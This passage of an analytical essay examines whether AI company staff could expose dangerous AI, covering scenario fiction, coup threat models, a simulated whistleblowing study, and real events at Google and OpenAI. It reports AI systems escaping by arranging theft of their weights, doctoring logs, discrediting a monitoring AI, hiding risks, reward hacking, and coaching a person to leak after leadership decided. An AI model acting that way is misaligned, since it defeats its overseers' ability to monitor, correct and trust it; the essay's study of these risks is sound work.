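The argument about China is probably what keeps Agent-4 running in the race ending, and it seems to have affected real readers too. *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, objects that people broadly treat the scenario as a recommendation, and as a cautionary tale about competition with China more than about unsafe AI. It points to an interview in which the US vice-president, JD Vance, indicated that he had read *AI 2027*. The interviewer, Ross Douthat, asked him whether the US government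 could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance, who might well sit on a committee like the one in the scenario, answered that he didn't know.

The team said in the scenario that neither ending was a recommendation, although it thought slowing down was the better choice. Its actual proposal, Plan A, followed in 2026. Alexander, who says he did a lot of the writing for *AI 2027*, explains in *Introducing Plan A* that the plan depends on a joint regulatory regime for AI.

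## Scenarios in which insiders are sidelined or replaced by AI

In the fictional *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's employees can do almost no useful work by June, but one can still leak a memo in October. Insiders are worse off in several other scenarios. In one, a copy of the dangerous AI has already escaped by the time the newspaper prints the warning. In others, a leader has replaced the people who might have objected.

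### A leak that comes too late

In early 2026, a participant in ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, a research training programme, worked with the AI Futures Project team on a variation of *AI 2027*. The variation keeps the 2027 dates but gives OpenBrain two American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each about a month behind. It also assumes that Agent-4, the model secretly working against OpenBrain, would fight back if it expected a shutdown. The US government is somewhat more competent than in the original, which helps the whistleblower.

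The first insiders to object are executives, some of whom argue in board meetings in the spring that the engineers need more time to fix their models before release. They lose to colleagues who want revenue and investment. NeuroMorph's model Neuro-2 then rewrites hospital software that dispenses medicine. It removes a safety check to make the software run faster, and four patients die. NeuroMorph's researchers read the model's logs and find that it had identified the risk of overdoses and not reported it.

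The company withdraws the model. Its safety team later finds that reward hacking (getting a good score without doing the task as intended) had seemed to decline largely because it had become harder to spot. The leaders then raise the share of computing power they devote to safety from 4 to 9 per cent. Nobody has to leak anything, because the deaths are already in the news. Congress passes a long-debated bill that requires AI companies to give their best models to the Department of Energy for testing.

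NeuroMorph gives its safety team more computing power but does not call a halt. OpenBrain is pulling ahead, so NeuroMorph starts using its next model internally, although it can't rule out that the misalignment has become even subtler.

At OpenBrain, the alignment researchers circulate their memo at the end of September, as they do in *AI 2027*. This time Agent-4 has contingency plans, and it acts on them because the evidence against it is growing. It does much of OpenBrain's security work, and it uses that position to let Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself and to cover their tracks. The scenario's heading for that month, "An Insider Threat", refers to Agent-4. On 10 October a whistleblower leaks the memo to the New York Times, without knowing that a copy of Agent-4 is already in China.

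The leak seems to work. It gives NeuroMorph and Elaris a final push to merge. Some people dismiss the memo as science fiction, but the President orders tests of Agent-4 and, by the end of the month, its shutdown. Meanwhile, the stolen copy has spread itself to computers around the world. In November it posts itself online for anyone to run and offers its services to dozens of governments. At the end of the story, there is peace on Earth, and two misaligned AIs possess three-quarters of space.

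Unlike faulty factory equipment, a model that handles its company's security may well read the memo reporting a problem with it. In this scenario, going through the proper channels therefore gives the model time to act. That is an argument for locking down a suspect model before discussing the problem, though few companies would find this easy.

The tests also sideline the researchers. Agent-4 and Elaris's best model, Elara-3, have to examine each other, and in a week they run hundreds of tests that would have taken human researchers months to devise. Elara-3 correctly concludes that Agent-4 is working against its makers. But Agent-4 has doctored its own logs and repeatedly points out oddities in Elara-3's behaviour, so the human scientists find the results ambiguous. The White House decides on the balance of probability, and the people who wrote the memo play no further part in the story.

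### Publishing the research instead

Only insiders can see the evidence against Agent-4, so the public depends on one of them to leak it. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 as a recommendation rather than a prediction, would remove most of that secrecy. In it, the US and Chinese governments agree to delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the proposal would force more transparency from AI companies and spread power across more companies and countries. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo called the relevant principle "total research transparency" and said it would make unsafe practices much easier for others to see.

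Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, written by a staff member at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for danger, describes total transparency as roughly letting anyone see whatever a company's AI researchers can see and run any experiment they can run. The main exceptions are customer data and the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If a company broke the spirit of a rule, outsiders could object in real time, including researchers at rival companies, who know the subject and have a strong incentive to complain.

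In its recent work on a report about the risk of losing control of AI, METR had to send companies specific questions, each with an obvious link to that risk. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact whatever they liked. One person compared this to auditing a building's security without blueprints, by asking "Are you aware of any doors that might be unlocked?"

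With total transparency, a worried engineer would not need to leak a training method, because rivals would already be arguing about it. She might still have to report things that never enter the research record, such as an instruction to leave a project out of the records. Kokotajlo's list of smaller policies to pursue in the meantime includes whistleblower protections.

The plan faces large obstacles because companies would have to give up extremely valuable secrets, and the United States would have to give up much of its lead over China. Planned Obsolescence expects that the world will probably have to settle for a more limited system based on outside auditors. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the people who proposed the plan put the chance of it, or something like it, at 5–20 per cent. For now, leaks and official reports will have to provide some of the information that open research would.

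### From no new hires to no employees

L Rudolf L's *A history of the future 2025-2040* (February 2025) describes a gentler version of the same trend. Most competent organisations stop hiring technical staff in about 2028. Existing employees needn't lose their jobs, but the organisations no longer bring in newcomers, who are often the most willing to ask why things are done a certain way. In the early 2030s, humans still make the real strategic decisions but hand more and more to AI. One reader asked why AI systems would still lack the necessary long-term planning skills by 2031. If they acquired those skills sooner, people would presumably hand over the decisions sooner.

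In this story, the company's leaders want to share safety findings, so no employee has to risk a career by leaking them. By 2027, researchers know how to train a model so that it will, or won't, accept later changes to its goals. The fictional Anthropic shares this and other safety results with OpenAI and Google. It also asks the State Department for permission to share them with Chinese companies, but the department refuses.

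Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) includes several scenarios, most of them a single paragraph, in which leaders use AI to take power. In one, an AI company builds a system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want additional ethical limits, but managers overrule them, saying the limits would harm productivity. In another, a popular president fills the executive branch with AI systems that put his directives first. He keeps replacing staff even as officials resign and the media protest.

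In another story, set in 2030, Dr Nathan Reeves runs a secretive government AI project. He gradually replaces its researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, then has those systems build a hidden loyalty to him into everything they design, including military robots. Eventually the robots surround the White House. In a separate story, a company's AI replaces all its employees, and when the government tries to break the company up, the chief executive has his robots build an army of tiny drones.

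| Scenario (fiction, except *AI 2040*) | Who objects | By what means | With what effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival companies: before release | Some executives | Arguments in board meetings | The companies release their models anyway |
| Rival companies: NeuroMorph | Safety team | Internal findings, after four public deaths | More computing power for safety, no halt |
| Rival companies: OpenBrain | Alignment researchers, then a whistleblower | Memo, then leak | Shutdown, after a copy has escaped |
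| *AI 2040* (a recommendation) | Outside researchers, including rivals | Inspection of open research | Governments can discuss a practice and agree to ban it |
| Forethought: AI company | Some engineers | Request for ethical limits | Managers overrule them |
| Forethought: president | Officials and the media | Resignations and protest | He replaces staff with loyal AI |
| Forethought: Reeves | No objector mentioned | None | He replaces the researchers and seizes power |
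| Forethought: drone army | The government | Attempt to break up the company | The chief executive seizes power |

The Reeves story is weak evidence that his researchers would keep quiet, because it is only a few paragraphs long and is meant to illustrate a danger. Dozens of teams of scientists lose their work, one after another, to machines that obey only Reeves, and they would have plenty to tell a congressional committee. But they could describe only the early stages, because Reeves orders the hidden loyalties after he has started replacing people, when there may be nobody left to see it.

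### Work that once needed many people

As Forethought puts it, even dictators have to rely on other people. Armies need soldiers, governments need civil servants, and companies need staff, and any of these people can refuse an order or tell someone about it. This has long limited leaders' power. These scenarios rest on the argument that if AI systems and robots could do all the work, and did what the leader said, the leader would no longer need anyone's cooperation.

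Raising a private army today takes many people a long time, so somebody notices. With AI to design the weapons and robots to build them, a small group might do it quickly and in secret. Similarly, building a hidden loyalty into a major model currently takes a lot of technical work, which would be hard to hide from colleagues at an AI company. A chief executive with a private workforce of AI researchers could have them do all of it.

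In Forethought's scenario, the AI would have to be far better than anything available in 2025, and better than top human experts at things like weapons design and hacking. It would also have to be loyal to the leader, and Forethought expects some pressure for AI systems that put the law first. Full automation would take time. During partial automation, the last few employees might gain power, since losing any one of them would badly hurt a company that depends on ten people. But the company can choose those ten very carefully and pay them enormous amounts.

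Automation can reduce employees' bargaining power, their access to information, and the number of people who know a secret, but not necessarily all at once. Bargaining power is the ability to hurt the company by refusing to work. When AI does the research, a strike by researchers does the company little harm, but they can still leak what they know.

Access to information matters more for leaks. In 2025, many employees of AI companies could use the newest models, with few safety limits, months before the public got a restricted version. Forethought expects companies to narrow that access as models become more dangerous. They have good reason to, because every additional user gives spies and thieves another way in. But chief executives may be able to insist on unrestricted, unmonitored use for themselves. Forethought therefore wants security strong enough to hold against a company's own executives,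 and wants a good number of people inside the company to have access to its most useful capabilities. These aims conflict, because limits on access that keep out thieves also keep out people who might witness wrongdoing.

People can also be misled about information they still have access to. In the rival-companies scenario, experts at the Chinese company DeepCent have the published results of the tests on Agent-4 and ask their own model, Deep-1, to help interpret them. Deep-1 is secretly allied with Agent-4 and steers the experts towards doubting the report.

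### Fifty people and five people

Cutting the number of people who know a secret makes a leak less likely. If each of *n* people independently has the same chance *p* of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Suppose *p* is 2 per cent over the whole life of a project. The chance of a leak is then about 10 per cent with five people, about 64 per cent with fifty, and over 99 per cent with the 250 people in *AI 2027*'s silo.

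A company could also cut the risk of a leak from fifty people to about 10 per cent by making each of them ten times less likely to leak. That would take vetting, surveillance and threats, and it might fail. If AI can do the work of forty-five of them, the company can get the same result by moving those forty-five to another project, and can honestly say it was cutting costs.

The 2 per cent figure is invented, and the assumption of independence is doubtful. People on the same project see the same evidence and talk to the same colleagues, so frightening evidence frightens many of them at once. Suppose that half of all secrets are so dull that nobody would leak them, while the other half are alarming enough to give each person a 4 per cent chance of leaking. The average is still 2 per cent, but the chance of a leak from fifty people falls from 64 to about 44 per cent, because potential leakers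 tend to be concentrated on the same projects. For five people, the chance barely changes, at about 9 per cent.

Each person's chance of speaking out may also depend on the size of the group. People in a group of fifty may wait for somebody else to speak, which is harder to do in a group of five. But investigators can find a leaker much faster among five suspects, and everyone in the group knows it. The five are also unlikely to be a random sample of the fifty. They would probably be senior people whom the leader trusts and who have the most to lose, so 10 per cent may be too high. A leak from one of them would at least be harder to dismiss, because a journalist is more likely to believe an executive who gave the order than an engineer who heard about it.

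During METR's first exercise with an evaluator working inside an AI company, one METR employee knew how things were going. According to Planned Obsolescence, he kept a poker face in meetings with his own manager for three weeks. This is weak evidence about whether people would hide a scandal, because he was keeping a legitimate confidence and only for a short time. In the rival-companies scenario, a small group also keeps a secret, arguably the biggest in history. Elara-3 tells the White House that the AIs have agreed to divide up space among themselves. Only the highest levels of the US government learn of the deal, and nobody leaks it.

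### Who still has the keys

In 2026, AI companies are still far from being run by a chief executive and AI systems alone. Kokotajlo expects faster progress than most people do, yet in late July 2026 his median estimate for when AI research would be fully automated was the end of 2028. Even by his estimate, the companies will probably need their researchers for a while. He also complained that AI companies are automating their own jobs first, and said it would be much better for the world if they automated them last. If he is right, employees at these companies may lose their leverage earlier than most other workers.

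People also have powers that don't depend on being better than AI at research. Somebody has to sign contracts, approve releases, give evidence to Congress and answer questions from evaluators. METR's questionnaires, for example, passed through its regular contacts, more senior staff, lawyers and communications staff, and each of them learned something about the company's risks. A better model doesn't automatically remove these people from the work, though a leader who wanted fewer witnesses could start to bypass them.

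### When the AI raises the alarm

Replacing employees with AI removes human witnesses, but the AI might object. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *'This is AI out of control': Claude disobeyed Anthropic CEO in simulations* (2026) reported a test in which Anthropic's model Claude did roughly that. The company was simulated, and no real employee leaked anything.

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 the name Atlas and a job as assistant to a fictional Anthropic safety team. They instructed it to be honest and do the right thing even when that was hard, and gave it a made-up history in which raising concerns internally had worked. In the scenario, the company was about to announce that its new model could resist attempts to get around its safeguards by packing a prompt with examples of bad behaviour, even with 150 examples.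 Atlas found an older test in which the model had failed at 15.

Atlas raised this with the head of evaluations, refused to help move the old results into a personal archive, and then went to the team leader and the company's leadership. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found in the transcripts that the reply came from a simulated version of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's real chief executive. The simulated Amodei said he had seen the evidence and would proceed, and Atlas accepted that the decision was his.

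Events in the simulation then became more suspicious. The company launched the model, the head of evaluations abruptly resigned, and the old results vanished from the shared drive. Atlas tried to email an outside audit team, but the system blocked the message. Atlas then gave a link to the evidence to Jenny, a junior researcher who had been asking it questions. It warned her about the risk to her job and said it wouldn't ask her to sacrifice her career. It also told her that a person could post in a channel shared with other companies, though it could not, and helped her word the post as an innocent question about methods. Jenny posted it, and researchers at other companies asked for the test to be run again.

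Another AI model played Jenny and her managers, following detailed instructions from the researchers. The instructions barred the characters from suggesting a leak, so the idea came from Claude, but Claude could easily see the outside auditors and the shared channel. The researchers were looking for failures and kept adjusting their scenarios until they found some. They warn that a model may behave differently if it recognises a test, even if it doesn't say so.

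The behaviour was also uncommon in its most direct form, where the model itself sends confidential information outside. Lynch and colleagues ran the scenario 20 times with each of 13 models from several companies, and this happened in 9 of the 260 runs. Opus 4.7 accounted for three of these and Opus 4.5 for none. The figures leave out cases like Jenny's, where the model coaches a person to send the information, because the researchers had no reliable way to count them automatically. The overall frequency of the behaviour is therefore unknown, even in simulations.

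Maury Shenk, who runs an AI alignment company, told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism that these scenarios can be set up to produce a particular outcome, and that Anthropic seems to have an incentive to present AI as very dangerous. Anthropic had not responded to the Bureau by publication. Shenk's first point is right, and the researchers more or less acknowledge it. His second is harder to reconcile with their decision to publish low counts such as nine in 260, although a headline about Claude defying its boss will reach more people than those counts.

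The simulation suggests that AI could give insiders back some of the information that automation takes away. Jenny would not have found the evidence without Atlas, and Atlas depended on her just as much because the company controlled which messages it could send. In a company like Reeves's, where no employee like Jenny remained, an AI in the same position could have told only the person giving the orders.

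An AI whistleblower would also have to be believed. In the rival-companies scenario, Elara-3 gives an accurate warning about Agent-4, Agent-4 responds by casting doubt on Elara-3, and human experts can't tell which is right. Unlike an employee, an AI has no career to point to and nothing to lose by speaking, and its critics can always say that someone wrote the prompt to get that result.

Many safety researchers would not want an AI to leak. Aengus Lynch, who led the study, told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism that such a leak was AI out of control even if the motives were ethical, since later models might act on selfish ones. He also asked who was accountable when the AI had supplied much of the information that motivated the leak. Under Anthropic's principles, Claude should prefer cautious steps, such as raising concerns or declining to continue, to drastic action on its own. Forethought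 likewise wants AI systems to refuse to help with hidden loyalties, and companies to log and review how staff use their models.

An AI that refuses orders would restore part of the check that employees provided, because a leader would again need its cooperation. But refusal doesn't inform the public, and a leader who controls the training can produce a more obedient model and try again.

That control also makes copies of an AI a poor substitute for fifty employees in the leak calculation. Copies of one model share the same training, so their decisions are far from independent. Their behavior still varies, and if Opus 4.7's rate of three in twenty held for a thousand copies with the same evidence and an open email account, a leak would be almost certain. But a company can measure that rate in advance and retrain the model until it falls, and it has no comparable way to test its staff.

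## Staff acting together: Google in 2018 and OpenAI in 2023

Employees acting together have changed major decisions at real AI companies, though not always to make the company more careful. In 2018, Google staff who wanted more caution got the company to give up a military contract. In 2023, nearly everyone at OpenAI signed a letter demanding the return of the chief executive the board had just dismissed, and he came back.

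### Google and Project Maven

Project Maven is a Pentagon programme that uses AI to interpret drone footage, and Google's cloud business had a contract to work on it. Staff worried that the results could help the armed forces choose targets for drone strikes. They raised this at a companywide meeting, where Diane Greene, the head of the cloud business, defended the deal. Staff also sent the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, a letter that Software Ethics Casebook reproduces in part. They wrote that "Google should not be in the business of war" and asked him to cancel Maven and to publish and enforce a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology.

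*Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018) reports that about 4,000 employees had signed by April. That was a small minority of Google's tens of thousands of staff. Google described its work on Maven as "non-offensive". In a New York Times report excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *'The business of war'*, a spokesman said most people had signed before the company had a chance to explain. He may have been right about the timing, but Google's explanation doesn't seem to have ended the protest.

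About a dozen employees resigned in May. Gizmodo (2018) called these the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision, but said the pressure had done little to sway the company. Google was still a leading contender for another big Pentagon contract. More than a thousand AI researchers then signed an open letter supporting the staff. Google hired from that research community, so the letter may have worried managers more than the resignations did.

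On 1 June Greene told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. *Google will not renew Pentagon contract that upset employees* (Wakabayashi and Shane, 2018) reported that the company hoped to head off a rebellion. That afternoon one of the protesters emailed the signatories to celebrate. The email, quoted in a Bloomberg report carried by The Star (2018), said Greene had also promised that Google would not pursue similar contracts with the Defense Department.

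The staff won less than they asked for. Google let the contract run out instead of cancelling it. It also published AI principles that ruled out developing AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. A ban on weapons is narrower than the ban on "warfare technology" the staff had wanted, because armed forces also buy a lot of software that isn't a weapon.

Google removed the pledge from its public website in February 2025, a little under seven years after making it (Nolan 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). In 2026 the company agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". About a thousand employees signed a letter against the deal, but Google kept to it and told staff that it "proudly" works with the US military.

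Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, said staff had less influence by then partly because the company had shut many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after Maven, which made organising harder. She also said that layoffs had weakened employees' position and that companies hoped AI might replace some engineers. By 2026 Google could also point out that OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and others had accepted similar terms.

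Google staff won a policy through their 2018 protest, but they gained no control over later changes to it. To keep the policy, they would have needed to be able to protest as strongly again, and management had years to make that difficult.

### Five days at OpenAI

In 2023 a non-profit board controlled OpenAI. Its duty was to put the company's mission, that advanced AI should benefit all humanity, ahead of profit, and its independent directors held no shares. On Friday 17 November, four of its six members dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. They were the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the independent directors Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. OpenAI's announcement (2023) said, without giving examples, that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the board's work.

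The dismissal followed complaints from insiders. Toner later described them in an interview transcribed in Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*. She said that in October two executives told the board they couldn't trust Altman, accused him of "psychological abuse" and sent screenshots as evidence. According to Toner, the executives have since tried to play down what they said. In a 2025 deposition, Sutskever said he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors and sent it in a form that would disappear because he worried about leaks. He said most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer.

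These complaints got through all five steps from a private worry to a decision. Then the rest of the staff heard about the decision.

- *Friday 17 November.* The board dismisses Altman, makes Murati interim chief executive and removes Greg Brockman as chairman. Brockman and several senior researchers resign.
- *Saturday 18 November.* Investors press for Altman's return, and the board discusses it.
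- *Sunday 19 November.* Altman and Brockman negotiate at OpenAI's offices. The board instead appoints Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, to replace Murati.
- *Monday 20 November.* Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest backer, says it will hire Altman and Brockman. Staff circulate a letter telling the board to resign and reinstate Altman. By the end of the day 747 of 770 employees have signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).
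- *Wednesday 22 November.* Altman is chief executive again. D'Angelo stays on the board, but Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lose their seats.

InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* reported that the signatories included Murati and Sutskever. Together they had supplied much of the case against Altman, and they were now threatening to follow him to Microsoft. Murati had also stayed in touch with him. Fortune (2026) reported a text exchange, later used as evidence in a trial, in which Altman asked her whether things were moving in a good or bad direction and she replied, "Sam this is very bad."

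### What the board said, and what OpenAI said later

Toner has since given examples of what the board meant by a lack of candour. She said the directors learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, and that Altman didn't tell them he owned OpenAI's startup fund. She also said he gave them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so they couldn't judge how well the processes worked. According to Toner, after she co-wrote a paper that seemed to favour OpenAI's rival Anthropic, Altman lied to other directors to try to force her out. She said he always had an innocent-sounding explanation for any single incident.

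Bret Taylor, who chaired the new board, replied that the outside law firm WilmerHale had reviewed the events. The firm concluded that the old board had not acted out of concern about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. Toner and McCauley pointed out that staff, press and public never saw the report.

The two accounts can be reconciled, because a board can dismiss someone for misleading it, including about safety processes, without believing that any particular product is dangerous. But the board's evidence had a weakness. Sutskever admitted in his testimony that he had taken much of his information from Murati and hadn't spoken to several of the people his memo named. He said he had since learned how important first-hand knowledge is.

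A jury heard some of this in 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's 2024 lawsuit. Musk accused OpenAI and Altman of abandoning the company's charitable mission. The jury found for OpenAI because Musk had brought his claims too late, so the verdict doesn't settle whose account of Altman's conduct is right.

### Why 747 people signed

The letter complained mainly about how the board had acted. It said that the process had "jeopardized all this work" and that the directors were "incapable of overseeing OpenAI" (quoted in SBS's *OpenAI is in crisis*). Many employees may have believed what the letter said. The board had removed a popular leader without notice and with one vague sentence of explanation.

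Toner offers other motives. People inside the company heard that it would collapse unless Altman returned at once. Some were about to make a lot of money from a tender offer, in which outside investors would buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Others loved their teams, cared about their work or didn't want to lose their jobs. She also said that employees had seen Altman retaliate against critics and were scared to oppose him. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley testified that the directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup".

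Toner has an obvious interest in explanations other than that 97 per cent of the staff thought she was wrong. Her claim about fear is also hard to check, because all but 23 employees signed the letter, and both frightened and loyal employees would have done so. The speed of the signing doesn't help much either. It could have been a preference cascade, in which people voice a view they had kept private because others have voiced it first. But once 500 colleagues have signed, some people will sign despite their doubts because refusing would make them stand out.

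The board had told almost nobody in advance because it expected Altman to do everything he could to stop his dismissal. The secrecy made the dismissal possible, but it also meant that employees heard Altman's side before any real case against him. Sutskever, a co-founder who worked with the staff every day, testified that he hadn't expected them to feel strongly either way. A scenario writer who has never met them should therefore be cautious about predicting what they would do.

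### What made the threats work

Both groups were hard to replace. The threat to OpenAI was close to total, because without researchers or engineers it could have kept its existing models running for a while but couldn't have built the next one. Google lost only a dozen people and could have replaced them, but its managers had to worry about how many of the other 4,000 might follow and how many researchers might turn down a job there.

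Engineers who left Google in 2018 could also expect other companies to want them. OpenAI's staff had a much better alternative, because the letter said Microsoft had assured them of jobs for every employee. According to California Insider, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he had offered a place at Microsoft to Altman, Brockman and any staff who left, to prevent OpenAI's collapse. The first person to resign normally risks leaving alone, but Microsoft's offer removed most of that risk, since staff could move together and keep the same boss. The staff's threat to resign was also conditional, so nobody had to leave if it succeeded.

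Each group also had a simple main demand. Everyone could see whether Google had renewed the contract and whether Altman was back as chief executive. Managers can much more easily accept a demand to "take safety seriously" without changing anything, since they can set up a committee and say they have done so. A request for more testing is clearer, but people can still argue about how much is enough.

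These conditions made the threats credible, but the companies also gave up relatively little by conceding. Google lost one contract and kept the rest of its business. At OpenAI, the staff wanted what Microsoft and other investors wanted, so it is hard to say how much the staff's pressure contributed to the outcome. Employees who wanted to stop work on their company's best model would be asking it to give up far more, and investors would probably oppose them. A large company also seems unlikely to offer them all jobs so that they could work more slowly.

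### Power that can favour less caution

A Brookings essay argues that technical staff may care more than their leaders about the risks of AI, and have less reason to maximise the value of company stock at all costs. Google's protesters fit this description fairly well. OpenAI's staff fit it less well, because many of them had shares to sell. If OpenAI's board had already included the staff-elected member that the essay proposes, and that member had followed the staff's wishes, they would have voted to keep Altman.

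Many of the staff probably thought they were saving a company with a good mission, and they were not voting against safety. But when they won, directors who had tried to oversee Altman more closely lost their seats. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified as a witness for Musk that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience". In 2024 the company disbanded her team and another that worked on keeping AI under human control. The timing doesn't prove that the change of board led to those decisions, but there is little sign that the revolt made the safety teams stronger.

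The employee protest in *AI 2027*, which stops the White House from replacing the company's chief executive, is therefore one of the scenario's more realistic details. It is surprising that the same employees accept the committee's vote to slow down so calmly, because most of them think the company's methods work well enough, and many presumably own shares that would lose value if a rival caught up. Judging by OpenAI in 2023, a workforce like that could have overturned the vote within a week.

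The scenario is partly excusable because by October its AI models do nearly all the research, so the company could survive a walkout. A writer who sets the slowdown earlier, while the company still depends on its staff, should consider having them sign a letter opposing the slowdown, with a rival ready to hire them all.

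## OpenAI's exit agreements and the 2024 disclosures

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI and later became the lead author of *AI 2027*, refused to sign the company's exit papers when he left in April 2024, though he expected to lose most of his family's wealth as a result. He took a much bigger risk than the employees who brought Sam Altman back in November 2023, who risked little because Microsoft had offered them jobs. A journalist obtained the papers a few weeks after he left, and within six days of her first article OpenAI had begun releasing former staff from part of what they had signed.

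### The departures of spring 2024

Kokotajlo said he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence. Lawfare reported that Cullen O'Keefe, another member of the governance team, also quit. OpenAI dismissed safety researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner the same spring.

On 14 May Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist who had helped dismiss Altman, announced that he was leaving. He called the company's progress "nothing short of miraculous" and praised its leaders. Hetzner (2024) took his message to mean that he was leaving for a personal project, not over safety. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team with Sutskever, wrote only "I resigned."

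Leike gave his reasons on 17 May, writing that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). In 2023, OpenAI had pledged a fifth of its computing power to his team, whose job was to work out how to control AI far more capable than people. According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker later reported that the team got only 1 or 2 per cent, on the oldest hardware. After the team's leaders left, OpenAI disbanded it.

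By August, Kokotajlo estimated that nearly half of the staff who had worked on long-term risks had left within several months, according to Fortune (2024). Kokotajlo is a critic of the company, and his estimate doesn't separate people who left in protest from people who left for other reasons. In May, outsiders could hardly tell the two groups apart, because most of those leaving said almost nothing. People wondered whether OpenAI had forced them out or they had seen some dangerous secret project.

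### What the exit papers required

On the day Leike explained his resignation, the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper gave a simpler reason for departing employees' silence in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (2024). She had seen the agreement OpenAI gave them when they left. It barred them from revealing confidential information (nondisclosure) and from criticising the company, even on the basis of public information (non-disparagement). Nondisclosure agreements are common in Silicon Valley, but OpenAI's ban on criticism lasted for life, and the company enforced it by threatening equity that employees had already earned.

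Equity is a share in the ownership of a company, and at OpenAI it often made up most of what an employee expected to earn. Equity "vests" as employees earn it gradually, on a schedule in their contracts. They think of vested equity as theirs, much like salary already paid.

Suppose a researcher resigns with $2 million in vested equity, which she has already earned. Under the documents Vox published the following week, she has 60 days to sign a release promising lifelong silence or lose all the equity. In two cases the offer expired after only seven days, which left little time to find a lawyer, and the company resisted requests for more time. An employment lawyer told Vox that a threat to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

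A departing employee who refuses to sign and hires a lawyer may face a different threat. OpenAI was a private company, so its staff couldn't sell shares on a stock exchange and had to wait for the company to arrange a tender offer. OpenAI told one former employee who refused to sign that he could not take part in future tender offers unless he did. He would still own his equity, and the company could truthfully say it had taken nothing from him, but he might be unable to sell it for years.

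OpenAI also had power over people who hadn't resigned. The incorporation documents of the company that managed its equity allowed that company to cut a dismissed employee's vested holdings to zero at its own discretion. A current employee who knew this had a reason to be careful even before deciding to leave.

According to The Decoder, Kokotajlo said the equity he expected to lose was worth at least 85 per cent of his family's net worth. Engadget's *OpenAI scraps controversial nondisparagement agreement with employees* mentions a former employee, apparently the same person, who put the loss at several times the family's net worth. Both figures could be right, because if the equity made up 85 per cent of everything the family had, it was worth between five and six times the rest.

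### How silence misled outsiders

The agreement also forbade people to admit that it existed. If a former employee could have told a reporter that she had signed something and couldn't comment, the reporter would have known to draw no conclusion from her silence, but this term meant she had to act as though she had no complaints.

An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose half of the people leaving a company are worried about safety. If everyone could speak freely, 30 per cent of the worried people and 90 per cent of the others would stay quiet. An outsider could then correctly estimate a 25 per cent chance that a quiet former employee is worried. But if a secret agreement keeps nearly everyone quiet, the true chance is about 50 per cent, and an outsider who doesn't know about the agreement would still estimate 25 per cent.

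The few public statements also give a skewed picture, because a non-disparagement clause allows praise but bars criticism. Sutskever's farewell message may have been sincere, but readers in May 2024 could not compare it with what his less satisfied colleagues would have written if they had been free to.

Current staff could make the same mistake about colleagues who had left. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, an online forum post, claims that the company stopped hundreds of former employees from criticising it and says readers should look for a "canary". The term comes from internet companies that posted a notice saying they had never received a secret government demand for customer data, so that they could take the notice down if they received one. Former employees who are free to criticise OpenAI can similarly say so publicly, which those under a secret agreement can't honestly do.

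### Six days in May

Altman apologised on 18 May, the day after Piper's article. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he hadn't known about the provision but should have, and that he was "genuinely embarrassed". In an internal message leaked to Vox, the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, acknowledged that the provision had existed since 2019 and said his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

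On 22 May Vox published the documents. Kwon had signed a letter containing the 60-day threat, and Altman had signed the incorporation documents in April 2023. OpenAI did not directly answer when Vox asked how the clauses got there without Altman's knowledge. Altman's signature doesn't prove he knew about them, since a chief executive may well sign long legal papers without reading every clause. Kwon's account is also awkward for the company, because it means managers had known of the problem for a month and were still using the old wording when the story broke.

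OpenAI told former employees in writing on 23 May that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. It also removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company was releasing most past employees from the clause. The exceptions were people whose clauses were mutual, meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them. Senior people with good lawyers seem most likely to have such terms, and they may also have the most to disclose.

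Going by the wording of that message, Kokotajlo should have kept his equity, though Engadget called this unclear at the time. Vox pressed OpenAI to promise that it would never exclude critics from tender offers. A spokesperson said only that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that the company didn't expect this to change.

### The Right to Warn letter

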